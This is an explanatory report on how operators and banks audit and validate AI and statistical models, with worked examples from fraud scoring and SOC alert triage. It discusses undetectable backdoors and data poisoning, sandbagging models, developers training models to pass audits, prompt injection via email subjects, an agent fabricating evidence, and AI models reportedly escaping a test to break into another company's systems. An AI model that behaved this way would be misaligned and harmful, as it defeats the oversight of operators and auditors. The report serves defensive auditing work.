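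All 56 models had something to find, and the agent paid no penalty for nine wrong guesses. An operator would need to know the false alarm rate too. Suppose that one in 100 rented models has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time but also accuses one clean model in ten. Among 10,000 models, the audit would correctly accuse 58 and wrongly accuse 990, so only

58 / (58 + 990) = 5.5%

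of its accusations would be right. It would pass 8,952 models, of which 42 would have a hidden behaviour, or about 0.5%. The operator started with a risk of 1%, so a clean audit would have roughly halved it. That is worth something, but most buyers would probably expect more from the word "audit".

### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues made the general case for deeper access before any of these experiments. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to the input affect the output, and use this to search for failures efficiently. The auditor can also train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary queries don't reveal, or study the model separately from the filters around it. If a filter hides a dangerous behaviour, a black-box auditor sees only the filtered answers and may learn nothing about what the model would do without the filter.

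They also argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. Queries can only provide examples of the model doing so or not doing so. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity would be stronger evidence that it doesn't. A developer that knows an auditor's questions in advance can also train the model to pass the audit without fixing the underlying fault.

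The main objection is that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model's weights, which other people could then misuse. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. They could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could also set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure, because some calculations could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

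Black-box auditing has practical advantages too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that it carries fewer of these risks, that an auditor can easily repeat it, and that it doesn't depend on how a model works inside. The same queries can therefore test two vendors' models, or one model before and after an update.

Deeper audits also take a lot of work. Taylor and colleagues' blue team spent up to 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 on each, and still got most of them wrong. Those hours exclude the time the team spent preparing its methods. Interpretability tools also need preparation. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of theirs too long and noisy for the agent and had to filter it in several stages.

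The experiments since 2024 support some of Casper and colleagues' points better than others. Further training was the blue team's most effective method, and the three teams that found the hidden objective had the training data. Black-box auditors lack the access needed for either. The evidence for reading a model's internals is weaker, since the tools helped auditors with some models and misled them about others. If a developer will grant an auditor only one extra kind of access, access to the training data may be more useful than access to the weights.

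### Behaviour that inspection can't find

Even complete access has limits. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will find, however well the queries are chosen. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. An auditor who could reliably find such a backdoor could also break cryptography that experts believe to be secure.

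For certain learning algorithms, they also proved that an auditor with the model's design, weights and training data could still be unable to detect the backdoor. White-box access therefore can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor. The proof doesn't show that any vendor has planted one, or that this result applies to large language models trained in the usual way.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more hopeful result about a weaker attacker, one who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. A defender with the weights can work out which inputs trigger the backdoor behaviour, using at most as many labelled examples as the attacker used, some that trigger it and some that don't. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender can run the same training to recognise it too.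 Experiments on four language models fitted the theory.

The examples are hard to get before an incident, because the waterworks does not yet know of any trigger inputs. Kaneko's result also does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have logs of the inputs that caused trouble. The waterworks would hold those logs and the vendor would hold the weights, so the two would have to cooperate.

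For an operator, all this strengthens the case for the guards described earlier, which don't depend on anyone finding the backdoor.

### What an operator can get when it rents

An operator that rents a model won't normally carry out such an investigation itself. It can start with the developer's system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. The card is free and may show that the developer never tested anything like the operator's intended use. But the developer chose the tests and decided which results to publish.

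An outside evaluation can be better evidence, depending on its terms. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. An independent laboratory's failure to find hidden behaviour is also weak evidence if the laboratory had only two days and could use the model only through a chat interface. An operator should therefore ask which version the evaluators tested, what access they had, how long they spent, who paid them and whether the developer could change the report.

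In the same paper, Miles Brundage and his co-authors propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would make such differences easier to see.

| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mostly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
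| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust and a wider range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No auditor can currently promise an operator that a developer isn't deceiving it. Even AAL-4 would be limited, because an honest company may not know about a behaviour its model picked up from poisoned data.

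Brundage and his co-authors also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An operator's contract could require notice whenever a finding lapses.

Secure on-site access is harder to negotiate. A single waterworks has little influence over a leading AI company, and few waterworks employ anyone who could use the access. Several utilities, or their regulator, might be able to appoint one team of auditors and share the results. For most operators, though, the most likely source of such audits is a law that requires the developer to undergo them.

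### Laws on auditing developers

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the first US law to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the audit requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The audits start in 2028. New York's law required only a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

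The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The report must explain any departure from the law and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

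Much of the audit concerns the developer's own safety framework, which the law requires it to publish and follow. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* lists what the framework must cover, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from tampering and theft, uses outside evaluators, and handles the risk that a model used inside the company could get around oversight. This information is useful to operators. For example, a utility would have a good reason to delay its purchase if an auditor reported that too many employees could alter the weights.

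The law deals with catastrophic risk, however, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An assistant that gives an engineer bad advice about a pump would probably fall outside this definition, so a developer could pass the audit and still sell a model unsuitable for a waterworks.

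Industry groups object that auditors have too little to measure against. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, a representative of the technology trade group TechNet says the law asks private companies to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. The experiments suggest that both are partly right. An accounting firm can check whether a developer followed its own procedures, but when specialists spent weeks looking for sandbagging models, most of the models they identified were not sandbagging.

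California has regulated the auditors instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 and Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires anyone to have an audit. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the laws. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or have an interest that would impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. Senate Bill 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials. On 18 September, Newsom issued an order bringing some deadlines forward by about a year.

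According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), California's rules cover only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A search for hidden objectives done for a utility might not be covered unless a state law called for one. An operator could still look for a registered auditor, since registration would show which standards the auditor claims to follow, but not whether it is good at finding concealed behaviour.

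The first Illinois audits won't begin until 2028, so an operator that signs a contract before then can't rely on them. It can ask for the right to see future reports, including redacted parts that affect its own use of the model. It should also ask to hear about safety incidents directly, because Illinois has developers report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours but not to a waterworks that uses the model.

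## How banks validate models they cannot open

Banks buy some models whose makers won't let them look inside, but supervisors still expect banks to test these models. Banks have probably been checking statistical models longer than any other critical sector. Guidance on examining credit-scoring models dates from 1997, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7. It covered every kind of model, from forecasts of bad loans to fraud detection.

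SR 11-7 asked banks to keep an inventory of their models. An entry for a fraud model might list its purpose, owner, data sources, known limits and last validation. If a data supplier admits to an error, the bank can look up which models used the data.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch has the wrong incentives, and one whom the head of trading can ignore has no influence, even if the analysis is good.

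Validation had three parts. The first was conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design and data suit its purpose. A loan model trained only on boom years, for example, has little basis for predicting defaults in a recession. The second was ongoing monitoring, which checks that the model still works as customers and markets change. The third was outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 should default. If 350 do, the bank has to find out whether the model is wrong or a recession has hit all the borrowers at once.

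### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a model review group when SR 11-7 appeared, and nine months later the group approved a model with a serious error. The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested spare deposits, held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Managers capped the portfolio's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss it should exceed on only about one day in 20.

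In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its limit on value at risk (VaR). At the end of the month it switched to a new model that cut its reported VaR by about half. Its traders kept adding to their positions, which were so large that rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

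JPMorgan's own task force had published its findings two months earlier. Staff ran the model by copying data by hand between Excel spreadsheets. To measure how much a rate had moved, one spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, the correct answer was 2/5, or 0.4, but the spreadsheet gave 2/10, or 0.2. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every result was half what it should have been.

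The review group had several chances to catch this. According to the task force, the reviewers concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the CIO, and accepted limited testing against past losses. They knew the manual process was prone to error. They decided they didn't need to compare the new model's results with the old one's, because the new model was more sophisticated. The modeller reported to one of the traders, and the reviewers were under pressure to finish quickly.

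The comparison they skipped would have taken almost no effort. When JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million. Somebody should have had to explain a gap that large, even though it doesn't prove the new model was wrong. The Senate inquiry found that the OCC had received notice in January of an expected 44% reduction in VaR and hadn't questioned it either.

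The spreadsheet was only one cause of the loss. The CIO breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers let the trading continue. Better validation would have given them another warning, but they might have ignored it too.

### What US regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but in weaker language. For example, the 2011 guidance said banks "should" maintain an inventory of models, which the new guidance describes as "common industry practice". The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still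 act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

The new definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would still count, since it applied statistical theory. But a busy validator could easily read the exclusion as permission to skip the spreadsheets that feed a model, and JPMorgan's error was in a spreadsheet.

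The agencies' guidance covers conventional machine learning, including most fraud scoring. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk management to decide on controls for these systems. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to sort out the hardest questions themselves.

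The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the federal government's new name for AI. The framework creates no new requirements and applies only to banks the OCC supervises. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that no other federal bank regulator had issued an AI-specific framework.

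The framework ranks systems by what could go wrong, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC (2026) says a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance probably excludes that basic agent, both because it is an agent and because it is rule-based software, so a bank that inventories only the systems that guidance covers could miss one of its riskier systems.

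Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's warning that validating a model once may be insufficient when its outputs vary or the vendor keeps changing it. The framework also suggests that a bank may treat any action outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. For example, an agent approved only to answer questions about balances might refund a fee. Even if the customer was owed the money, the refund would show the bank that its agent can make payments.

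*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times based on unnamed sources, reported in October that the three US agencies were already asking banks whether they could clearly track and audit the decisions of AI agents, including those used in cyber defence.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took a broader approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which it published in May 2023 and which took effect a year later. The statement's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm from weak models. The regulator expects banks to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, so it knows whom to ask when validation fails. The statement applies in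 full only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, which leaves out many smaller banks.

SS1/23 doesn't exclude generative AI. Under it, banks should also consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions, even when these methods don't count as models. A British bank would therefore find it harder to leave the basic payment agent out of its checks. But the statement predates most banks' use of agents and gives little practical help with testing them.

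### When the vendor keeps the model closed

Under the new US guidance, the same principles apply even if a bank never receives a vendor's code, data or method. The bank should learn what it can about the design and the development data, have its own staff or outsiders validate the product, and keep comparing the product's outputs with actual outcomes.

The Central Bank of the UAE's *Use of Vendors and Other Third Parties* says a bank that can't see a product's code may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and benchmarking (comparing the product with another model). The central bank also expects vendors to supply test results and say where their product may be unreliable.

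ProSight's *Mind the Model Gaps* reports that software vendors often resist explaining how their models work, and that a consortium of banks has drafted contract clauses to get enough information before a product goes live. Trevor Woolley, who manages model risk at Berkshire Bank, says in the same piece that banks can't pass the risks to the vendor. User guides are a poor substitute for the missing information because vendors write them to help customers operate the software, as RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* points out. RiskSpan sells validation services and so has an interest in making this point, but JPMorgan's reviewers made a similar mistake when they relied on material from the people whose model they were checking.

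### Testing a fraud model from outside

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores card payments from 0 to 1,000, with higher scores for more suspicious payments. Staff can review 5,000 of the million payments each month. A validator from outside the fraud department can send test payments to the model but can't see how it works.

She starts with a €200 payment at an electronics shop, from a phone the customer hasn't used before. The model gives the payment a score of 480. She then changes only the amount.

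| Amount | Score |
|---|---|
| €200 | 480 |
| €600 | 640 |
| €999 | 730 |
| €1,001 | 310 |
| €1,850 | 310 |

The score should not drop sharply at €1,000. She tries €1, and it also scores 310. The bank's payment file writes large amounts with a comma, and the model apparently reads only the digits before it, so it treats €1,850 as €1. The vendor's model may be good, but the fault is in how the bank connected it. She found the fault only because she sent her tests through the same connection as real payments, and a thief could also find it by making a few trial purchases.

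Next she builds a simple formula with five inputs. It reads amounts straight from the bank's database, so it can't have the same fault. She uses the formula and the bought model to make separate lists of the 5,000 most suspicious payments from the same month. The two lists have 3,000 payments in common. Of the 2,000 payments only on the formula's list, 900 are for more than €1,000, compared with ten of the 2,000 only on the bought model's list. She can see this difference on the first day, without knowing which payments were fraudulent.

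Customers take time to notice fraud and report it. Three months later, the bank has confirmed 1,000 frauds among the million payments.

| | Bought model | In-house formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 700 | 600 |
| False alarms | 4,300 | 4,400 |
| Frauds that the other model missed | 180 | 80 |
| Value of those frauds | €27,000 | €93,000 |

The bought model caught 100 more frauds than the formula, but the formula would have saved the bank €66,000 more because most of the frauds that it alone caught were large. In a report that gave only the number of frauds caught, the bought model would look like the better choice. The bank should correct the file and repeat the comparison before deciding anything about the vendor.

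The bank also uses the confirmed frauds to test the vendor's claims. The vendor says that half of all payments scoring above 900 are fraudulent, so about 500 of every 1,000 such payments should be fraud. The bank has confirmed 400 of 1,000, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 30. Either the claim doesn't hold for this bank's customers, or many victims haven't complained yet, so the bank checks again a month later.

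This only works if the bank finds out which flagged payments were fraudulent. It usually does when staff phone the customer, but if it blocks payments automatically, it may never learn which ones were legitimate. To find out, it could let a random 1% of flagged payments through, which would be 50 payments a month. At the bought model's rate, about seven of those would be fraudulent, costing roughly €1,000 a month if they averaged €150 each.

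The tests also take very different amounts of time. The validator can save her test payments and rerun them within an hour of every update, but the vendor may have replaced the model twice before three months of fraud reports come in. The bank therefore has to record which version of the model produced each score.

### The right to inspect a supplier

A bank can't learn from outside testing who is able to alter the vendor's model or how the vendor checks its updates. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, gives them a way to ask. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. They may copy relevant documents on site, the supplier must cooperate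 fully, and no other term of the contract may limit these rights. The supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect its service, and the contract must provide for an orderly exit.

These rights are harder to use against a large cloud company. If 1,000 banks each sent three auditors for five days a year, the company would host 15,000 auditor-days, or about 60 auditors every working day. Many of them would ask the same questions about the same data centre. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect other customers' rights. The detailed EU rules also allow banks to share an audit or use the supplier's certificates, though a bank may not rely on certificates alone over time. If the banks shared audits in groups of 50, the total would fall to 300 auditor-days, and each group could afford specialists that few of its members could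 hire alone.

One drawback of sharing an audit is that a joint team will examine what the banks have in common, such as access controls, but probably not details specific to one bank, such as how it uses commas in its payment files. Inspecting a model or having access to its weights also may not be enough to determine whether it is safe.

AI products lengthen the supply chain. A fraud-detection vendor may send the details of each payment to a language model from another company, which runs on a third company's cloud. The bank has a contract only with the vendor, so the vendor has to obtain rights from its own suppliers that match the bank's. A small vendor may have no more influence over a leading AI developer than a small bank does.

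DORA partly addresses this by having EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A company on the list that refuses information or an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. This is far more pressure than one customer could apply, but the authorities assess the supplier's resilience and will not check whether a particular bank's model catches fraud.

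American banks have to negotiate for comparable access. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks add AI terms to their vendor contracts to cover audit rights, material changes to the product and cooperation with investigations. A large bank can insist on such terms more easily than a community bank.

### What a power or water company could copy

Sensitivity tests transfer well because they need no history of failures. A waterworks could feed its dosing model a range of flows and turbidity readings on a test machine and look for sudden jumps in the dose. Its engineers have an advantage over the bank's validator because they can use chemistry to estimate how much chlorine a given flow needs, while no comparable law predicts fraud. For the same reason, they often already have a benchmark in the conventional formula that the model replaced.

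How useful outcomes analysis is depends on what the model predicts. A power company that forecasts demand every hour gets 8,760 results a year, each within an hour or so of the event, which is better evidence than the bank's slow fraud reports. Predictions of rare failures are much harder to check. With 1,000 confirmed frauds, the bank can estimate its model's 70% detection rate to within about three percentage points. A utility whose model predicted seven of its last ten pump failures also has a rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%.

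When engineers prevent a failure the model predicted, for example by replacing a pump, they can't learn whether it would have happened. A waterworks can't test its model by letting suspected contaminations through, as the bank can with a few suspicious payments at a cost of about €1,000 a month. It can at least take the old pump apart, look for wear, and record what it finds next to the prediction.

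Large banks employ teams of validators, but many water companies have nobody with the necessary skills. Several utilities that use the same product could share a validator, as banks share audits, but each would still have to test its own sensors and connections. The validator would need the authority to delay a launch, which may be difficult in a small company where the person who chose the product is also the only one who understands the plant.

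Supervision is the hardest part of the banks' approach for utilities to copy. Bank examiners visit regularly and already ask about models. Electricity companies in North America are audited against mandatory cybersecurity standards, but the auditors check matters such as who has access to a control system, not whether its forecasts are accurate. Without an examiner, a utility's board or insurer would have to ask for the validation report and reject one written by the vendor.

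Utilities would also have to guard against an intruder who swaps the model after validation. The 2026 banking guidance discusses wrong assumptions, bad data and misuse, but not this threat. A waterworks that copied the banks' methods would still need to check, every time the model starts, that it is the version the validator approved.

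## Auditing an AI tool in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. If its AI tool dismisses an alert about an intruder, the SOC may not learn of the mistake for months, because the intruder keeps quiet. By contrast, when a bank's fraud model misses a theft, the bank usually finds out because the customer complains.

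### What AI does in a SOC

Detection software raises alerts, and analysts first triage them, deciding whether each one points to an attack or to a harmless event that matched a rule. AI can rank the alerts so analysts see the most worrying ones first. It can investigate an alert by searching logs and looking up suspicious addresses, and close the alert if it finds nothing wrong. It can also respond to an attack, for instance by locking an account or disconnecting a computer from the network.

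Some products combine several of these jobs. Microsoft has an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts spend no time on them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious design in a university's SOC, where an agent gathers evidence and drafts a report but an analyst makes the decision.

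Most practitioners seem to prefer the cautious design. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC workers at 17 organisations. One security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to help handle "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within too short a time to travel between them. Others disagreed about letting AI act. One analyst considered it too risky, while another pointed out that an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That delay may be acceptable in an office, but not for an engineer who needs access to a substation's controls during a storm.

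Analysts also use general chatbots for more routine tasks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* summarises a study of 45 analysts in one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group, 31%, were about understanding or writing commands, and another 22% were about writing and editing text.

Figures on infrastructure operators come from Bridewell, which sells security services, so they deserve some caution. Bridewell surveyed 600 security staff at British infrastructure organisations for its 2026 report. According to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*, 36% of the organisations used AI to automate incident response and 35% used it to support threat hunting, the search for intruders that alerts have missed. "Automating incident response" could mean anything from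 drafting a report to isolating a control-room computer.

### Why most alerts are false

SOCs want AI to close alerts because nearly all alerts are false, even when the detectors are good. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 20 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it raises

20 × 0.99 = 19.8 true alerts

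999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

so the share of alerts that are real is

19.8 / 1,019.8 ≈ 2%.

Someone who closed every alert without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so a triage tool that a vendor advertises as 98% accurate may be of no use.

A higher detection rate would hardly change this, because catching every malicious event would add only one real alert every five days. If engineers cut the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, about one alert in six would be real.

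### Australia's advice to defenders

The December 2025 guidance dealt mainly with AI in industrial plants. On 27 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on using AI to defend networks. The agency advises organisations to test a tool in their own environment before relying on it, because vendor claims and demonstrations are not enough. The tests should include noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity. Organisations should check the tool's outputs against evidence, keep its actions traceable and protect detection logs from tampering. People should approve high-impact actions. The tool should act alone only when the action is narrow, reversible and approved in advance.

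The directorate also suggests that buyers ask vendors for measured results from real operations and for a demonstration of how to reconstruct the tool's inputs, decisions and outputs after an incident. It suggests asking how the product discourages analysts from trusting it blindly.

A shorter statement from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed on 24 July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The directorate recommends starting AI agents on clearly defined, lower-risk jobs and giving them more autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. It also recommends that operators log what agents do and which tools they use, and that they be able to halt agents and, where necessary, reverse their actions. It refers readers to the joint guidance on agents for more detail.

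Neither publication specifies how many tests are enough or what error rate is acceptable. The May advice describes a SOC that gradually builds confidence in its platform's ability to suppress false alerts, but it doesn't explain how the SOC builds that confidence. Analysts who see only the alerts a platform passes on can become very confident in it because they don't see its worst mistakes, which are the genuine alerts it suppresses.

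### An audit of a tool that closes alerts

An imaginary electricity company has ten detectors like the one above, each monitoring a different system. Together they raise about 10,200 alerts a day, of which about 200 come from real attacks, mostly phishing and other common kinds. The company wants a language-model agent to investigate every alert, close about 10,000 a day and pass the other 200 to analysts.

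An auditor from outside the SOC examines the tool with help from an experienced analyst who had no part in choosing it. This keeps the audit independent, just as banks separate model validators from the people who build the models.

| Step | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Scope and permissions | The approved purpose, the types of alert the tool may close, a list of its account's permissions, and the results of attempts to exceed them |
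| Data and suppliers | A map of the logs the tool reads and where the data goes, a list of the models and companies involved, and contract terms on storing and reusing data |
| Test design | A plan written before the test, past alerts with known outcomes, staged attacks, and misses counted by type of alert |
| Audit trail | Complete records for a random sample of closures, and a count of alerts received, closed and passed on |
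| Human review | How often analysts reopen closed alerts, how long they spend on each, and how many deliberately planted mistakes they catch |
| Changes and drift | A dated list of changes to the model, its instructions and its data, with test results after each change |
| Failure drill | A timed record of working without the tool and of finding and reopening old closures |
| Findings and sign-off | An owner and deadline for each finding, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk |

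### Permissions and data

The company approved the tool only to close alerts. But when the auditor lists the permissions of the tool's account, she finds that it can also disconnect computers from the network, because the vendor's standard installation includes that permission. She tests it on a spare laptop, and the laptop loses its connection. An intruder who took control of the tool could use the same permission to cut off the control room.

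The university's agent could use only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a failed investigation wasted time but did no other damage. A tool that closes alerts needs slightly more power. Anyone can reopen a closed alert, but analysts do so only if something makes them look at it again, and by then the attacker may have had a week to act. For some alerts, such as those about remote logins to substations, the auditor should therefore treat closure as a high-impact action, even though it looks like the kind of reversible action the Australian advice allows.

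She next tests how the tool handles missing data by disconnecting the logs from the substations' remote-access system. With no login records to check, the tool finds no suspicious logins and closes the alert as harmless. It should have reported that evidence was missing. The university's agent also lacked information in 12 of 108 cases, where its lookups returned nothing and analysts had to identify a device, a user or the contents of some traffic by hand. If a tool closes alerts by itself, no analyst is there to supply the missing information.

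Attackers can also write some of what the tool reads. An email's subject line, for example, might contain an instruction to close the alert, which is called prompt injection. Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed raised this or similar attacks without being asked. The auditor therefore includes such instructions in some of her test alerts.

Finally, she asks which companies receive the data and in which countries they process it. An alert can reveal a substation's network layout, so the answer matters even if the tool works perfectly.

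### Testing what the tool closes

A test has to let the tool gather its own evidence. If the testers gave it a file with all the relevant evidence, they wouldn't learn whether it can find that evidence itself. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark that is a useful model. An AI agent starts with one alert and searches a working log system before deciding whether to close the alert.

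The simplest test of a tool already in use is to recheck a random sample of its closures. Suppose analysts recheck 300 and find no missed attacks. If 1% of the closures were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

At 95% confidence, the company can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 1% of closures. With 10,000 closures a day, that still allows 100 missed attacks a day. The detectors raise only about 200 real alerts a day, so the tool could be dismissing half of them and still have a reasonable chance of passing.

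By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the dosing model, a sample of *n* closures with no misses rules out miss rates above about 3/*n*. To show that no more than 0.01% of closures are missed attacks, or one a day, analysts would have to check about 30,000 closures without finding a miss. At ten minutes each, this would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the missed attacks they look at, a sample of 300 with no misses found rules out only miss rates above about 1.25%, rather than 1%.

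Staged attacks are much more informative than randomly chosen closures, nearly all of which are harmless. The company's security staff stage 100 safe imitation attacks that set off the detectors, varying the computers and times as in a test of an intrusion detector. If the tool closed none of the resulting alerts, its miss rate for such attacks would be below about 3% by the rule of thumb, or fewer than about six of the 200 real alerts a day.

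The tool dismisses four of the 100 attacks, all of them among the 25 on remote access to substations. Reporting only the overall success rate of 96% would hide that the tool dismisses about one in six of the attacks the company fears most.

Staged attacks can include only techniques the testers thought of, so the company also needs to keep rechecking ordinary closures. It can recheck a larger share of the dangerous types, such as every closure involving a substation, and only a small sample of the rest.

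### Following one closure through the records

The auditor picks 30 alerts that the tool closed and asks an investigator to reconstruct each decision without the vendor's help. A summary written by the tool is not enough for this, so the investigator needs the original alert, every search the tool ran, the raw results, the model and instructions in use at the time, and the final verdict.

In one incident at the university, the agent's draft listed a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The agent had made it up, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from. An auditor who has the raw results can search them for the domain and find that the agent never received it.

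The records also have to preserve what people removed. Analysts deleted the agent's expressions of uncertainty from their final reports in 26 of the 108 cases. They may have been right to do so, but an investigator who saw only the final report would overestimate the agent's confidence.

The auditor also compares the number of alerts sent to the tool with the number it handled. On one day, the detectors sent 10,200 alerts, and the tool closed 10,000 and passed on 180. The other 20 were lost after a connection timed out. Nobody had reviewed them, and a sample of closed alerts would not have included them.

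### Whether people notice the tool's mistakes

The company plans to have analysts review some of the tool's work, so the auditor needs to know whether they would catch its mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag. Errors of omission are the greater danger when a tool closes alerts.

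Microsoft's trial provides some of the clearest evidence. Bono, who works for Microsoft, had 167 professional analysts from outside the company each sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and knew that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A third received the emails in the order the agent had put them, but knew nothing about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some by changing its verdicts and reasons.

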